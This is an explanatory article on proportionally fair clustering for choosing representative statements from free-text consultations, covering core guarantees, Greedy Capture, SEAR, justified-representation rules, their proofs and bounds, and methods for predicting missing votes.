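Write d(i, y) for the distance from participant i to a center y, which here is a statement that could go on the slate. For a slate X, d(i, X) is the distance from i to the nearest center on it. Given a number α of at least 1, the slate is in the α-core if there is no group S and center y for which both of the following hold:

- |S| ≥ n/k, so the group fills a quota;
- α × d(i, y) < d(i, X) for every i in S, so y is more than α times closer to each member than anything on the slate.

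The number α is called the core factor, and a smaller α gives a stronger guarantee. Chen and colleagues called the property proportionality. Later authors took the word "core" from game theory, where it means the outcomes that no group can improve on by breaking away.

When α is 1, the slate is in the exact core, so no quota-sized group can name a statement that is closer to every member than any statement on the slate. When α is 2, a group has a valid complaint only if some statement is less than half as far from each member as the nearest one on the slate. If 500 people, a full quota, are each 0.9 from the nearest statement on the slate and 0.5 from a missing one, the slate is 1.8 times as far away. That rules the slate out of the exact core but not out of the 2-core.

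As with JR, a group's complaint fails if even one member would not gain enough, but larger groups still get more protection. If 2,000 people are close to a missing statement, fewer than 500 of them can be more than α times closer to it than to the slate.

The factor α does not weaken the guarantee for a quota of people who all wrote the same text. Their distance to that text is zero, and α times zero is still zero, so a slate in the α-core must include a statement at exactly their position, however large α is.

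### Greedy Capture

Chen and colleagues find such slates with an algorithm called Greedy Capture:

1. Draw a ball of radius 0 around every possible center and let all the balls grow at the same rate.
2. As soon as a ball contains at least n/k people who have no center yet, open its center, which means putting it on the slate. Assign those people to it.
3. Let the balls around open centers keep growing. When one reaches somebody who has no center yet, assign that person to it.
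4. Stop when everyone has a center.

Each time the algorithm opens a center, it removes at least n/k people from consideration, so it opens at most k centers. If it opens fewer, the organisers can fill the remaining places as they like. An extra center never increases anyone's distance to the slate, so it cannot create a complaint.

In the earlier example on which k-means failed, four people are at 0, four at 1, two at 20 and two at 24. There are three places, so the quota is four. If the possible centers are the participants' own positions, Greedy Capture runs as follows:

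- **Radius 0.** The balls at 0 and at 1 contain four people each, so both centers open.
- **Radius 1.** These two balls reach each other's people, who already have a center, so nothing changes.
- **Radius 4.** The ball at 20 reaches the two people at 24 and now contains four people without a center. The ball at 24 contains the same four, so there is a tie. Suppose that 20 opens.

On the slate of 0, 1 and 20, ten of the twelve people are at distance zero from a center. Only the two at 24 could get closer, and they are half a quota, so the slate is in the exact core. The k-means slate of 0.5, 20 and 24 is not in the α-core for any α, because the four people at 0 are a full quota and a center at 0 would reduce their distance to zero.

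The result depends on which centers are possible. If a center could be anywhere on the line, a ball of radius 2 around 22 would contain the last four people, and the slate would be 0, 1 and 22. That slate is also in the exact core.

A computer can sort the distances between participants and possible centers and go through them from smallest to largest, rather than simulate growing balls. For 5,000 participants whose own texts are the possible centers, there are 25 million distances, which an ordinary computer can sort in seconds.

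The algorithm also doesn't need to keep growing open balls. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (2026) proves the same core factor for a version that stops growing them but lets people switch to a nearer center at the end.

### Why the factor is never above 1 + √2

In any metric space, Greedy Capture produces a slate in the (1 + √2)-core, a factor of about 2.414. To prove this, suppose a quota-sized group S objects to the slate and names a center y. Let j be the member of S furthest from y, and let r be the distance between them.

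When the balls reach radius r, the ball around y contains all of S. If no center had captured anyone in S by then, y would open. But y is not on the slate, since S would not be asking for it if it were. So some center x on the slate must have captured a member i of S by radius r, which means the distance from i to x is at most r.

Let t be d(i, y)/r, a number between 0 and 1. Two members of the group now limit how much the whole group can gain:

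- Member i is at most r from x and exactly tr from y, so y is at most 1/t times closer.
- Member j can reach x by way of y and i. By the triangle inequality, the distance from j to x is at most r + tr + r, or (2 + t)r. Since j is r from y, y is at most 2 + t times closer.

A group can object only if every member would gain by more than a factor of α, so α must be below both 1/t, the limit for i, and 2 + t, the limit for j. If t is 0.25, these limits are 4 and 2.25, so j's is lower. If t is 0.8, they are 1.25 and 2.8, so i's is lower. Because 1/t falls as t grows and 2 + t rises, the lower limit is largest where the two are equal. This happens when t² + 2t = 1, so t is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and both limits are 1 + √2. No group can object when α is 1 + √2 or higher.

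The first half of the proof also shows that Greedy Capture satisfies JR if participants approve every statement within a distance r of their own position. If a quota of them all approve y, Greedy Capture has chosen a center within r of at least one of them, so that person approves a statement on the slate. The same slate satisfies JR for every r, so the organisers do not have to choose a cut-off.

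The second half needs the triangle inequality, so the factor holds for Euclidean distance. Greedy Capture opens the same centers with cosine distance, 1 − s, but the factor then becomes its square, about 5.83.

Kellerhals and Peters (2025) point out in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* that the proof works for any group size with which Greedy Capture opens at most k centers. Organisers can therefore use the smaller Droop quota and keep the same factor.

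### A slate that almost reaches the limit

Micha and Shah (2020), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited*, showed that 1 + √2 is the best factor Greedy Capture can guarantee, even when the only possible centers are the participants' own positions. A small example on a line comes close to this factor. Eight people fill two places, so the quota is four. Two people are at −90, one is at 0, one at 100, one at 141, two at 242 and one at 10,000.

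At radius 100, the ball at 0 contains the first four people and opens. The ball at 141 would have contained four people at radius 101, but by then the person at 100 already has a center. The ball at 0 keeps growing and absorbs the others, so no second center opens. If the organisers give the free place to the person at 10,000, four people have a complaint:

| Position | People | Distance to the slate | Distance to 141 | How many times closer |
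|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 41 | 2.44 |
| 141 | 1 | 141 | 0 | infinitely |
| 242 | 2 | 242 | 101 | 2.40 |

All four would be at least 2.39 times closer to a center at 141. Giving them the free place would have removed the complaint. Organisers should therefore look for the group with the most to gain before filling any places that Greedy Capture leaves open.

### Why no method can always reach the exact core

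Chen and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 in every metric space. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, give a simple set of distances that shows why:

| | Center a | Center b | Center c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If only a is on the slate, replacing it with b would halve the distance for persons 1 and 2. Replacing b with c would then halve it for persons 2 and 3, and replacing c with a would halve it for persons 3 and 1. The same kind of cycle made some complaints under BJR impossible to satisfy.

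With one place to fill, two people out of three have a claim under the Droop quota because they are a majority. Under the Hare quota, only the whole population has a claim to a single place. Adding a distant second trio with three centers of its own, as in the BJR example, extends the example to the Hare quota. With three places for the six people, one trio has at most one center nearby, and two of its members can halve their distances.

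Cookson and colleagues proved that copying works in general, so a core factor that is unattainable under one quota is also unattainable under the other. This let them search for worse examples in the simplest setting, where one center has to satisfy every possible majority. Geometers had studied this setting separately as the β-plurality problem, and Kellerhals and Peters showed that it is the same as proportional clustering with one center and the Droop quota.

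For a given α, an arrow is drawn from one center to another whenever a majority of people are more than α times closer to the second. A center with no outgoing arrow is in the α-core. If every center has an outgoing arrow, some of the arrows form a cycle. Cookson and colleagues proved that, for a given number of centers, it is enough to examine examples where a cycle passes through every center and there are no more distinct groups of people than centers. This made the problem small enough for an optimisation program.

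With three or four centers, the worst possible factor is 2. With five it is 2.0775, and with six it is 2.1019. The program was too slow for more centers, so for an example with 37, the researchers decided by hand who would prefer which center and used the computer only to find the distances. That example rules out any factor below 2.1508, the first improvement on the general lower bound in seven years. The best possible factor could still be anywhere between 2.1508 and 2.414.

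Approval ballots are easier in this respect. Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (September 2026) that a slate in the corresponding exact core always exists, and they gave an efficient algorithm that finds one.

### Lines, trees and Euclidean space

Some metric spaces allow better guarantees. Micha and Shah note that if all positions are on a line, choosing every (n/k)th participant from left to right gives a slate in the exact core. Anyone who prefers a center that isn't on the slate, between two neighbouring centers that are, must also be between those two, and fewer than n/k people are. In the twelve-person example, this method selects the fourth, eighth and twelfth participants, at 0, 1 and 24.

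The idea extends to trees, which are networks of points without loops, with distance measured as the number of links between two points. Micha and Shah's algorithm starts at the outermost points and moves toward a chosen root. Whenever a point and everything beyond it contain at least n/k people, the algorithm opens a center there and removes that part of the tree. The open centers divide the remaining points into pieces with fewer than n/k people each. Anyone outside a piece must pass an open center, which is closer to them, to reach a point inside it. Only the people in that piece can therefore prefer the point to every open center, and there are too few of them to object.

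Embeddings are points in Euclidean space with hundreds of dimensions, where no such division is available. Micha and Shah proved that Greedy Capture still achieves a factor of 2 in Euclidean space if centers can be anywhere. Their proof uses the fact, known to the Greek geometer Apollonius, that for two points x and y, the points at least α times closer to y than to x fill a ball. On a line with x at 0 and y at 3, for example, the points at least twice as close to y run from 2 to 6, so the middle of the ball is at 4, slightly beyond y.

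Suppose that a group objects by naming y, and let x be the center that captured the group's first member, i. Let D be the distance from x to y. Everyone in the group is more than α times closer to y than to x, so the whole group fits in a ball of radius Dα/(α² − 1). The middle of this ball was available as a center and would have opened once its own ball reached that radius, so the distance from i to x is at most Dα/(α² − 1). The distance from i to y is smaller still, by a factor of more than α. By the triangle inequality, D is at most the sum of these two distances, which is less than

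Dα/(α² − 1) × (1 + 1/α) = D/(α − 1).

This is possible only if α is below 2, so no group can object at a factor of 2.

The proof assumes that Greedy Capture can open a center in the middle of the ball, where there may be no text. In the eight-person example, a ball centered at 171 would have captured the four people with the complaint when its radius reached 71, before the ball at 0 opened. Greedy Capture could not choose that center from the participants' own positions because nobody is at 171. Its factor of 2 therefore does not apply when the slate must be chosen from existing texts.

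Placing centers freely also makes the algorithm slow, because it has to find the smallest ball that contains a quota of people. This problem is NP-hard in high dimensions, so no known method solves every case quickly. Micha and Shah use an approximate search to get arbitrarily close to a factor of 2. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) gives a fast approximation algorithm for freely placed centers in general metric spaces.

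The exact core can be empty in Euclidean space too. Micha and Shah give an example with three centers to place and two distant groups of three people, each forming a triangle with sides of length 1. One triangle has to share a single center. If that center is in the middle of the triangle, it is 0.577 from each corner, but any two of the people would prefer the point halfway between them, which is 0.5 from both. Their distance would shrink by a factor of 1.155, and Micha and Shah show that wherever the shared center goes, some two people could both get closer by at least that factor. Under city-block distance, which adds up the differences in each coordinate, Greedy Capture cannot guarantee a factor below 2.414, and no method can guarantee one below 1.4.

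### The proof that a factor of 2 is always possible

Cookson, Deltl and Oh (August 2026) proved in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* that a slate in the 2-core always exists if every participant's own position may serve as a center. This holds even under the Droop quota, and the slate can consist entirely of participants' positions.

A town on a 12 km ring road illustrates the proof. A third of the residents live at each of km 0, km 4 and km 8, and the town can build one park anywhere on the road. Under the Droop quota, any two villages are together large enough to be entitled to a park. If the park is at km 0, the villages at km 4 and km 8 are each 4 km away, and both would be 2 km from a park at km 6. If the park is at km 1, those villages are 3 and 5 km away, and would be 1.5 and 2.5 km from a park at km 5.5. Wherever the park is, some other site would halve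 the distance for two villages.

In the first step of the proof, the town can divide the park into fractions. Each pair of villages has two-thirds of the population, so it would like two-thirds of a park halfway between its two villages. Every village belongs to two of the three pairs, so each pair's plan gets a weight of one half. The combined plan puts a third of a park at km 2, km 6 and km 10, which gives every village two-thirds of a park within 2 km. No pair can do better with its two-thirds of a park, because no point is less than 2 km from both villages. All three villages together cannot do better with a whole park either.

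In general, let δ be the smallest share of the population that exceeds 1/(k+1) and therefore has a claim, which is two-thirds in the example. The total amount to distribute among the possible centers is 1, and a group with a share w of the population can propose its own distribution of an amount w. Each person's radius is the distance within which they find an amount of at least δ. Cookson and colleagues show that there is always a distribution for which no group can propose another that reduces every member's radius.

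The proof uses a theorem that the economist Herbert Scarf published in 1967. It guarantees an outcome that no group can improve on, if the groups' plans can always be combined as in the ring example. For each person, the weights of the groups they belong to must add up to 1. The combined plan then uses a total amount of at most 1. Each group's plan places at least δ within the distance it guarantees a member, so the weighted average also places at least δ within the distance that each person's groups guaranteed them.

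The second step turns the fractions into whole centers:

1. Draw a ball around each person with that person's radius.
2. Go through the people from the smallest radius to the largest. Put a person's position on the slate if their ball does not touch the ball of anyone already chosen.

The chosen balls do not overlap, and each contains at least δ of the total, which is 1. Since δ is more than 1/(k+1), at most k balls are chosen. Each unchosen person's ball touches a chosen person's ball of equal or smaller radius, so the distance between the two people is at most twice the unchosen person's radius.

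Suppose that a group with a claim could name a center y that is less than half as far from each member as the slate is. Everyone's distance to the slate is at most twice their radius, so y would be strictly within every member's radius. The group could then put an amount δ at y and reduce every member's radius, which the first step ruled out.

On the ring road, every radius is 2 km and neighbouring balls touch, so the method chooses only one village, for instance km 0. The other two villages are 4 km away. A park at km 6 would be 2 km from each of them, but a valid complaint requires an improvement of more than a factor of 2. The ring also shows that no method can guarantee a smaller factor. In their June paper, Cookson and colleagues adapted the ring so that every possible center is somebody's position, by keeping 30% of the people in each village and spreading the other 10% around the road.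 The unavoidable factor approaches 2 as the number of positions increases.

ChatGPT-5.6-Sol generated the proofs of the theorem and all its supporting results. The researchers first asked it to solve the general problem, and it failed after many rounds of thinking. When they asked only about a single center, it found a short proof that solved a fractional version of the problem and rounded the answer. They gave this proof back to the model and suggested a similar strategy for any number of centers. It then found the argument based on Scarf's theorem, which the researchers verified and rewrote for clarity.

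The theorem shows that a good slate exists but does not give a fast way to find one. Trying every slate would take too long, because there are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose ten statements from 5,000. Turning fractions into centers is quick, but finding the fractions requires finding the outcome that Scarf's theorem guarantees. In general, that problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. A faster method may still exist for the specific case of clustering.

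### Which guarantee applies to free text

The following factors are known for the Hare quota:

| Possible centers | Best proven factor | No method can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed list, in any metric space | 2.414, with Greedy Capture | 2.1508 |
| Any list that includes every participant's position | 2, with no fast algorithm known | 2 |
| Anywhere in Euclidean space | 2, with Greedy Capture | 1.155 |
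| Anywhere, with city-block distance | 2, with no fast algorithm known | 1.4 |
| Any point of a tree | 1, with Micha and Shah's algorithm | 1 |

A slate of participants' own statements belongs in the second row, and Cookson and colleagues give the selection of user-written opinions as an application of their theorem. The organisers must treat every participant's text as a possible center. If they first remove texts that are long, rude or badly written, some positions may be lost, and only the first row is certain to apply. They can add statements by officials or a language model, and the second row still applies as long as the participants' own texts remain on the list. The theorem also covers objections in favour of an added statement, although the slate contains only participants' texts.

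Organisers who want a fast method can run Greedy Capture on the participants' texts, which guarantees a factor of 2.414. If they don't have exact distances, they can use a ranking of the statements from nearest to furthest for each participant. Kellerhals and Peters proved that these rankings are enough to guarantee a factor of 2 + √5, or about 4.24, which earlier researchers had shown to be the best possible with rankings alone. A slate achieves this factor if, for every value of r, it satisfies JR when everyone approves their r nearest statements.

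Even if the embedding places people who agree close together, these factors protect compact groups much better than scattered ones. Suppose the members of a quota-sized group are all at distance 0.2 from some statement, a cosine similarity of 0.98. With a factor of 2.414, at least one of them has a statement on the slate within 0.48, a similarity of 0.88. If the members are instead 0.6 from the statement, a similarity of 0.82, the guaranteed distance is 1.45, a similarity slightly below zero. If no two texts in a consultation are that far apart, any slate meets this condition. With a factor of 2, the guaranteed distance would be 1.2, a similarity of 0.28.

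## What is a group owed when it is large enough for several statements?

On a slate of ten statements, a group with 10% of the participants is large enough to claim one place. A group with 40% is four times that size, but neither JR nor the α-core entitles it to four places. Under both, one statement that suits all its members is enough to meet every claim the group has.

*Proportionally Representative Clustering*, by Aziz, Lee, Chu and Vollen, gives an example of how lopsided the result can be. Eleven centers represent 10,000 people at position 0 and 1,000 people at position 1, so the quota is 1,000. A slate with one center at 0 and ten at 1 is in the exact core because everyone has a center at distance zero, even though the group at 0 is ten times as large.

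### Rules that count statements

Two stronger versions of JR let the claim grow with the group. Both apply to any group that fills at least ℓ quotas and whose members all approve the same ℓ statements or more, where ℓ is a whole number from 1 to k:

- Under proportional justified representation (PJR), the slate must include at least ℓ statements that somebody in the group approves.
- Under extended justified representation (EJR), at least one member must approve ℓ or more statements on the slate.

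When ℓ is 1, EJR and PJR are both the same as JR. EJR implies PJR, because if one member of the group approves ℓ of the selected statements, the group as a whole has the ℓ approved statements that PJR requires.

In a made-up consultation about a park, five statements are chosen to represent ten residents, so the quota is two residents per statement. Residents 1 to 4 make up two quotas, and all four want more trees (A) and a cleaner pond (B). Residents 1 and 2 also want a ban on dogs (C), while 3 and 4 want to let dogs off the lead (D). Residents 5 and 6 want a playground (E) and a paddling pool (F), 7 and 8 want a café (G), and 9 and 10 want more parking (H).

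| Slate | Statements that anyone in the group of four approves | Most that one member approves | JR | PJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, E, F, G, H | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| C, D, E, G, H | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| A, B, E, G, H | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |

On the first slate, four residents share one statement while two others have two statements. The second slate satisfies PJR with two contradictory statements about dogs, but leaves out everything the four agree on. EJR rules out this second slate.

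One could go further and require a statement that the entire group approves, a rule that *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) lists as strong justified representation. But sometimes no slate can do this for every quota-sized cohesive group. A slate that satisfies EJR always exists, as Aziz and colleagues proved when they introduced the rule.

EJR still requires a lot of agreement. Suppose six of the ten residents, who make up three quotas, each approve only two of the same three statements, and no statement is approved by all six. Fully justified representation (FJR), which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced in 2021, covers such groups. If every member of a group with ℓ quotas approves at least β of the same ℓ statements, then some member must approve at least β statements on the slate. Here β is 2, so at least one of the six residents must approve at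 least two statements on the slate.

How much the choice of rule matters depends on the votes. *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (2025) examined participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In 275 cases, some committee satisfied JR but not EJR+, a slightly stronger form of EJR. In another 70, every committee that satisfied JR also satisfied EJR+. The committees had room for half the candidates, so the share of cases in which the rules differ could be quite different when ten statements are chosen from thousands of texts.

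Under any method that satisfies PJR, a voter can also sometimes gain by hiding their approval of a statement, as *Proportionally Representative Clustering* shows using an earlier theorem. The new committee then includes every statement they approved on the old one and at least one more that they approve.

### Buying statements with weight

The same authors extend PJR to distances and call the result proportionally representative fairness (PRF). For any group with at least ℓ quotas and any distance y, if at least ℓ possible centers are within y of every member, the slate must include at least ℓ centers that are each within y of at least one member. Kellerhals and Peters point out in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (2024) that this amounts to applying PJR at every distance cut-off at once, with each person approving all centers within the cut-off.

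Greedy Capture can violate PRF because it removes everyone whom an open center reaches, however many there are. The authors of PRF replace removal with a payment. Their algorithm, the Spatial Expanding Approval Rule (SEAR), works as follows:

1. Give every person a weight of 1 and let a ball grow around every possible center.
2. When the people inside a ball have a total remaining weight of at least n/k, put its center on the slate.
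3. Reduce the weights of the people in that ball by n/k in total. Any way of dividing the cost among them will do.
4. Continue until the slate has k centers.

Everyone together starts with a weight of n and each center costs n/k, so the weight pays for exactly k centers.

Suppose ten people fill five places and each person's own text is a possible center. Five people are at 0, three at 10 and two at 14, and the quota is two. At radius 0, the five people at 0 open two centers, which uses 4 of their weight of 5. The three at 10 open one center and also have a weight of 1 left, while the two at 14 open one and have none left. At radius 10, the leftover weights at 0 and 10 add up to 2, which is enough to open the fifth center at one of those positions. Greedy Capture would open one center at each position and stop, leaving two places unfilled. The organisers could then give both places to the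 three people at 10, who would have three centers while the five at 0 had only one.

To prove that SEAR satisfies PRF, suppose a group with ℓ quotas has ℓ possible centers within y of all its members, but fewer than ℓ centers on the slate are within y of even one member. When the balls reach radius y, at most ℓ − 1 centers have used up any of the group's weight, so at least n/k of it remains. At least one of the group's ℓ nearby centers is not on the slate, and the group has enough weight left to add it. SEAR would therefore have added that center before letting the balls grow further.

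The stronger rule does not weaken the core guarantee. Any slate that satisfies PRF is in the (1 + √2)-core, the same factor of 2.414 that Greedy Capture guarantees. SEAR is also fast enough for a large consultation. With 5,000 texts and ten places, its main loop takes roughly 250 million simple steps.

EJR does not carry over to distances so easily. In another example from *Proportionally Representative Clustering*, two people are at 0 and two at 1, and the possible centers are at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The slate has two places, so each pair has a claim to a center at its own position. Meeting both claims gives the slate 0 and 1. But all four people together fill two quotas, and both centers at 0.5 are within 0.5 of everyone, so EJR at that cut-off requires somebody to have two centers within 0.5. On that slate, everyone has only one. PJR accepts it because each of its centers is within 0.5 of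 somebody.

### Guarantees for individuals and for rankings

These group rules also protect individuals. Individual fairness, a separate idea from 2020, uses a distance r for each person, the smallest distance within which they find a quota of people, counting themselves. A slate is β-individually fair if everyone has a center within β times their own r.

Kellerhals and Peters proved that satisfying JR at every cut-off guarantees β = 2, provided that participants' own texts are possible centers. If a quota of texts lies within r of a person's text, JR gives at least one of them a center within r. That neighbouring text is itself within r of the person's, so the center is at most 2r from the person's text. For example, if a quota of texts is within 0.4 of someone's text, the slate has a statement within 0.8 of it, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.68. Somebody with unusual views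 has a large r and so gets a weak guarantee.

They also proved that the α-core implies individual fairness with a factor of 1 + α, and that β-individual fairness implies the 2β-core. A method designed for one property therefore also provides some guarantee under the other, but neither property entitles a large group to several statements.

For larger groups, a natural test is to compare each member's second, third or qth nearest statement as well as the nearest. In *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation*, Kalayci and Kempe (2026) call the set of slates that are stable under all these comparisons the uniform core. A group with ℓ quotas may propose ℓ statements, and it has a complaint if, for some q, every member's qth nearest statement would be more than β times closer than it is now. They proved that this requirement is equivalent to PRF up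 to a constant factor. A slate in the β-uniform core satisfies PRF with distances stretched by β, and a slate that satisfies PRF exactly is in the 5-uniform core.

SEAR also has a version for rankings, in which each person approves their nearest statement, then their two nearest, and so on. It satisfies PJR at every step, and Kalayci and Kempe proved that this implies PRF with distances stretched by a factor of 3. The reverse is false. In their example, people at 0, 4, 8 and 12 choose two of three possible centers, at 3, 6 and just below 9. The distance version first opens 6, which is within 2 of the people at 4 and 8, and then the center near 9. The people at 0 and 4 are a full quota and both rank 3 first, but 3 is not selected. The ranking version selects 3 and the center near 9, so everyone gets their first choice.

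| | Distance version | Ranking version |
|---|---|---|
| Core factor | 2.414 | 4.24 |
| Stretch needed for PRF | none | 3 |
| Uniform core factor | 5 | 7.61 |
| PJR for every length of ranking | can fail | always holds |

The core factor for rankings comes from later work on the β-plurality problem. Organisers who trust an embedding's rankings more than its exact distances have a reason to accept these weaker factors, and they don't need to convert cosine similarities into distances.

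Rules based on total distance are less reliable. Kalayci and Kempe describe k equal groups, each one unit from all the others. The slate has two centers at the first group's position, one at each of the next k − 2 and none at the last. No group of two or more quotas could reduce its total distance by switching to a single new center, yet the last group, a full quota of people, has no center at its position. When a rule adds up distances, the short distances of well-represented people can offset the long distances of neglected ones.

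### When people care who is in their group

How the software groups participants makes no difference if officials only read the slate. It matters when organisers show participants as opinion groups, as Polis does, or use the groups to seat people at discussion tables, because people may then object to those they are grouped with as well as to their group's statement.

In the model of Caragiannis and colleagues, clusters have no centers, and a person's loss is either the average distance to the other people in the cluster or the distance to the furthest one. A clustering is in the α-core if no quota-sized group could reduce every member's loss by more than a factor of α by forming its own cluster. Their version of Greedy Capture grows balls around people and stops each ball once it has captured a quota, because newcomers could make the cluster worse for those already in it. The people left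 at the end form a cluster regardless of what they think, so presenting that cluster as a shared opinion would be wrong.

This algorithm guarantees a factor of 2 for the distance to the furthest member. For the average distance, the factor is 2n/k − 3 when n/k is a whole number. With 5,000 people and ten clusters, that is 997, which is no real protection. Caragiannis and colleagues could not determine whether the exact core always exists for the furthest member. Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty* that it does not always exist. For any number of clusters from three up, they found examples in which no clustering achieves a factor below about 1.148.

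The clustering version of FJR avoids this problem. A quota-sized group has a complaint only if it could form a cluster in which its worst-off member would do better than its best-off member does now. This is BJR's common threshold in another form, and the same kind of algorithm works. It repeatedly picks, from the remaining people, the cluster of at least n/k in which the worst-off person has the lowest loss. The result satisfies FJR exactly, however people's losses depend on their clusters. Finding the best cluster each time is NP-hard, but the fast algorithm comes within a factor of 2 when a person's loss is the distance to the furthest member of their cluster, and within a factor of 4 when it is the average distance to the members.

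People may care about both the statement that represents them and who else is in their cluster, and it can be impossible to meet a separate fairness guarantee for each. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* gives an example with six people and three clusters. The people form two trios that are very far apart, each with a close pair and a third person further out. If only the other people in a cluster matter, each pair needs its own cluster, so the two outer people have to share the third. Its center can be near only one of them. The other could join a member of the neighbouring pair, and both would be much closer to a new center. No clustering is therefore in the α-core for both kinds of loss, whatever value of α is used for each.

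The paper's main theorem shows that a clustering in the 3-core always exists when a person's loss is their distance to the center plus their distance to the furthest person in the cluster. This holds even if the two distances come from different data, such as texts for the first and votes for the second. The algorithm first builds clusters by the method used for FJR and records the worst loss r in each. It then lets people move to a cluster they prefer, but only if no original member's loss would rise above 1.5r. A faster version guarantees a factor of about 6.46 instead of 3.

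### Several statements or several copies?

A party with 40% of the seats in a parliament has 40% of the votes, but statements on a slate don't vote, so giving a large group several of them needs a different justification. Kellerhals and Peters note that PJR can force a slate to include centers that are nobody's nearest. They consider JR more sensible when people care only about their nearest center, and PJR the natural rule when people benefit from several representatives.

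For free-text opinions, the better argument for giving a large group several statements is that its members' views differ. Suppose 40% of participants oppose a road, and four equal parts of this group object to its cost, noise, route and effect on wildlife respectively. Each part fills a quota and may already be entitled to its own statement under JR or the core. The stronger rules matter more if the group has eight reasons, each held by 5% of participants. One general statement against the road could then satisfy JR for the whole group, while PRF can secure four statements near the group's views.

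PRF does not require a large group's statements to differ. If 2,000 of 5,000 participants send in the same campaign letter and every copy counts as a possible center, a slate of ten must include four copies. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* proposes a rule called distinctive representation, meant to capture a group's unique and defining opinions. BJR's equal shares instead spread a large group over several statements.

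A group can also be given too much representation. In *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space*, Jerrett and Anshelevich (2025) introduced a rule against over-representing any set of people and found that existing algorithms for fair committees violate it. Their rule is for settings where everyone wants the whole committee to be close to them, so it fits a citizens' panel better than a list of opposing views.

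Organisers with reliable counts can show a group's size without using extra places by printing the number of supporters beside each statement. If they want several statements per group, they can merge identical and nearly identical texts before running SEAR. The guarantee then applies to the texts that remain. In the campaign example, the slate would include the letter once and the three nearest different statements, which might come from people outside the campaign.

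## How do representative slates compare with popular or bridging ones?

When participants vote on each other's statements, organisers can compare slates by approvals instead of distances, but most of the votes are missing. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, counted the votes in two Remesh sessions about campus protests and the right to assemble. Each participant voted on about 20 of the 1,020 comments in one session and about 25 of the 1,296 in the other, so roughly 98% of the possible votes were missing.

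### Deciding which comments to show

Halpern and colleagues avoid guessing the missing votes. In their model, participants arrive in random order and each votes on at most t of the m comments. They ask how many participants an algorithm needs before it can select k comments that satisfy justified representation (JR).

If the organisers decide in advance who will see which comments, they may need an enormous number of participants to find a slate that satisfies justified representation (JR). Suppose the slate has two places, half the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve comments 2 and 3. All three comments have 50% approval, but a slate of 2 and 3 includes nothing that the first half approves, so JR requires comment 1. The organisers can discover this only by showing the same person at least two of the three comments, and 200 comments form 19,900 pairs. Halpern and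 colleagues found harder examples, in which the number of participants needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. At that rate, doubling the comments multiplies the participants needed by 2,048.

Their own method uses earlier votes to decide what to show next. It relies on Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which gives a slate 1 point for the first statement a participant approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, and averages the points over all participants. Reweighted Approval Voting uses the same weights and can violate JR, but it never removes a statement once selected. The new method does:

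1. Start with any k comments.
2. Show new participants the current slate together with some of the other comments.
3. Find the comment that would add most to the average score. If it would add at least 1/k, put it on the slate and remove the comment whose loss costs least.
4. Repeat until no comment would add 1/k.

The final slate satisfies justified representation (JR). If a quota of participants had all approved the same comment but nothing on the slate, adding that comment would have given each of them a full point and raised the average by at least 1/k, so the method would not have stopped. The slate also satisfies extended justified representation (EJR), which entitles larger groups to more statements.

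The method can make only a limited number of swaps. After a new comment joins the slate, a participant who approves j of the k + 1 comments would lose 1/j of a point if any one of those j were removed. These possible losses add up to at most 1 per participant. On average, the new comment accounts for at least 1/k of a point, which leaves at most 1 − 1/k for the k older comments. Removing the older comment with the smallest average loss therefore lowers the score by at most (1 − 1/k)/k, so each swap raises the score by at least 1/k². No slate can score more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so a slate of ten needs at most 292 swaps.

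This calculation assumes that the organisers know exactly what share of the population approves each combination of comments, but in practice they have to estimate the shares from a sample. The number of participants required then grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, but it starts very high. For 200 comments, five places, 20 votes per person and 95% certainty, the formula that Halpern and colleagues prove gives more than four billion participants.

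Their experiments needed far fewer. They simulated 13 Polis conversations with 87 to 1,000 participants, 20 votes per person and slates of five, seven or ten comments. In 83% of cases, a refined version of the method, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often, passed a test that guarantees EJR. Choosing the most approved comments failed this test in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. The simulations filled in votes that participants never cast and left out comments with more than 60% approval because they make the test too easy.

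On a live platform, the method would have to control which comments people see. The guarantee also doesn't cover late comments if too few people vote on them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline.

### Predicting the missing votes

Remesh predicts the missing votes with STUMP, which combines a language model with patterns in the votes. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, by Konya, Qiu and colleagues, introduces the model. STUMP learns a list of numbers for each participant and a way to convert each statement's embedding into a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the participant agrees with the statement. The votes therefore help determine which differences between texts affect the predictions.

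Lequeu and colleagues tested STUMP and other methods on 14 consultations by hiding 15% of the known votes. STUMP offered the best balance between predicting individual votes and preserving the overall pattern of opinion, but no method preserved the overall pattern well. The researchers used the known votes to calculate a range of plausible approval rates for each statement. No method's completed table stayed within this range for more than 95% of the statements in any consultation. They also measured the largest error in any group's approval rate for each statement, which averaged 21.7 percentage points for the best method. Part of that figure is probably noise, because the campus protest session had fewer than one hidden vote per statement. Methods that predicted more individual votes correctly were hardly better on either measure.

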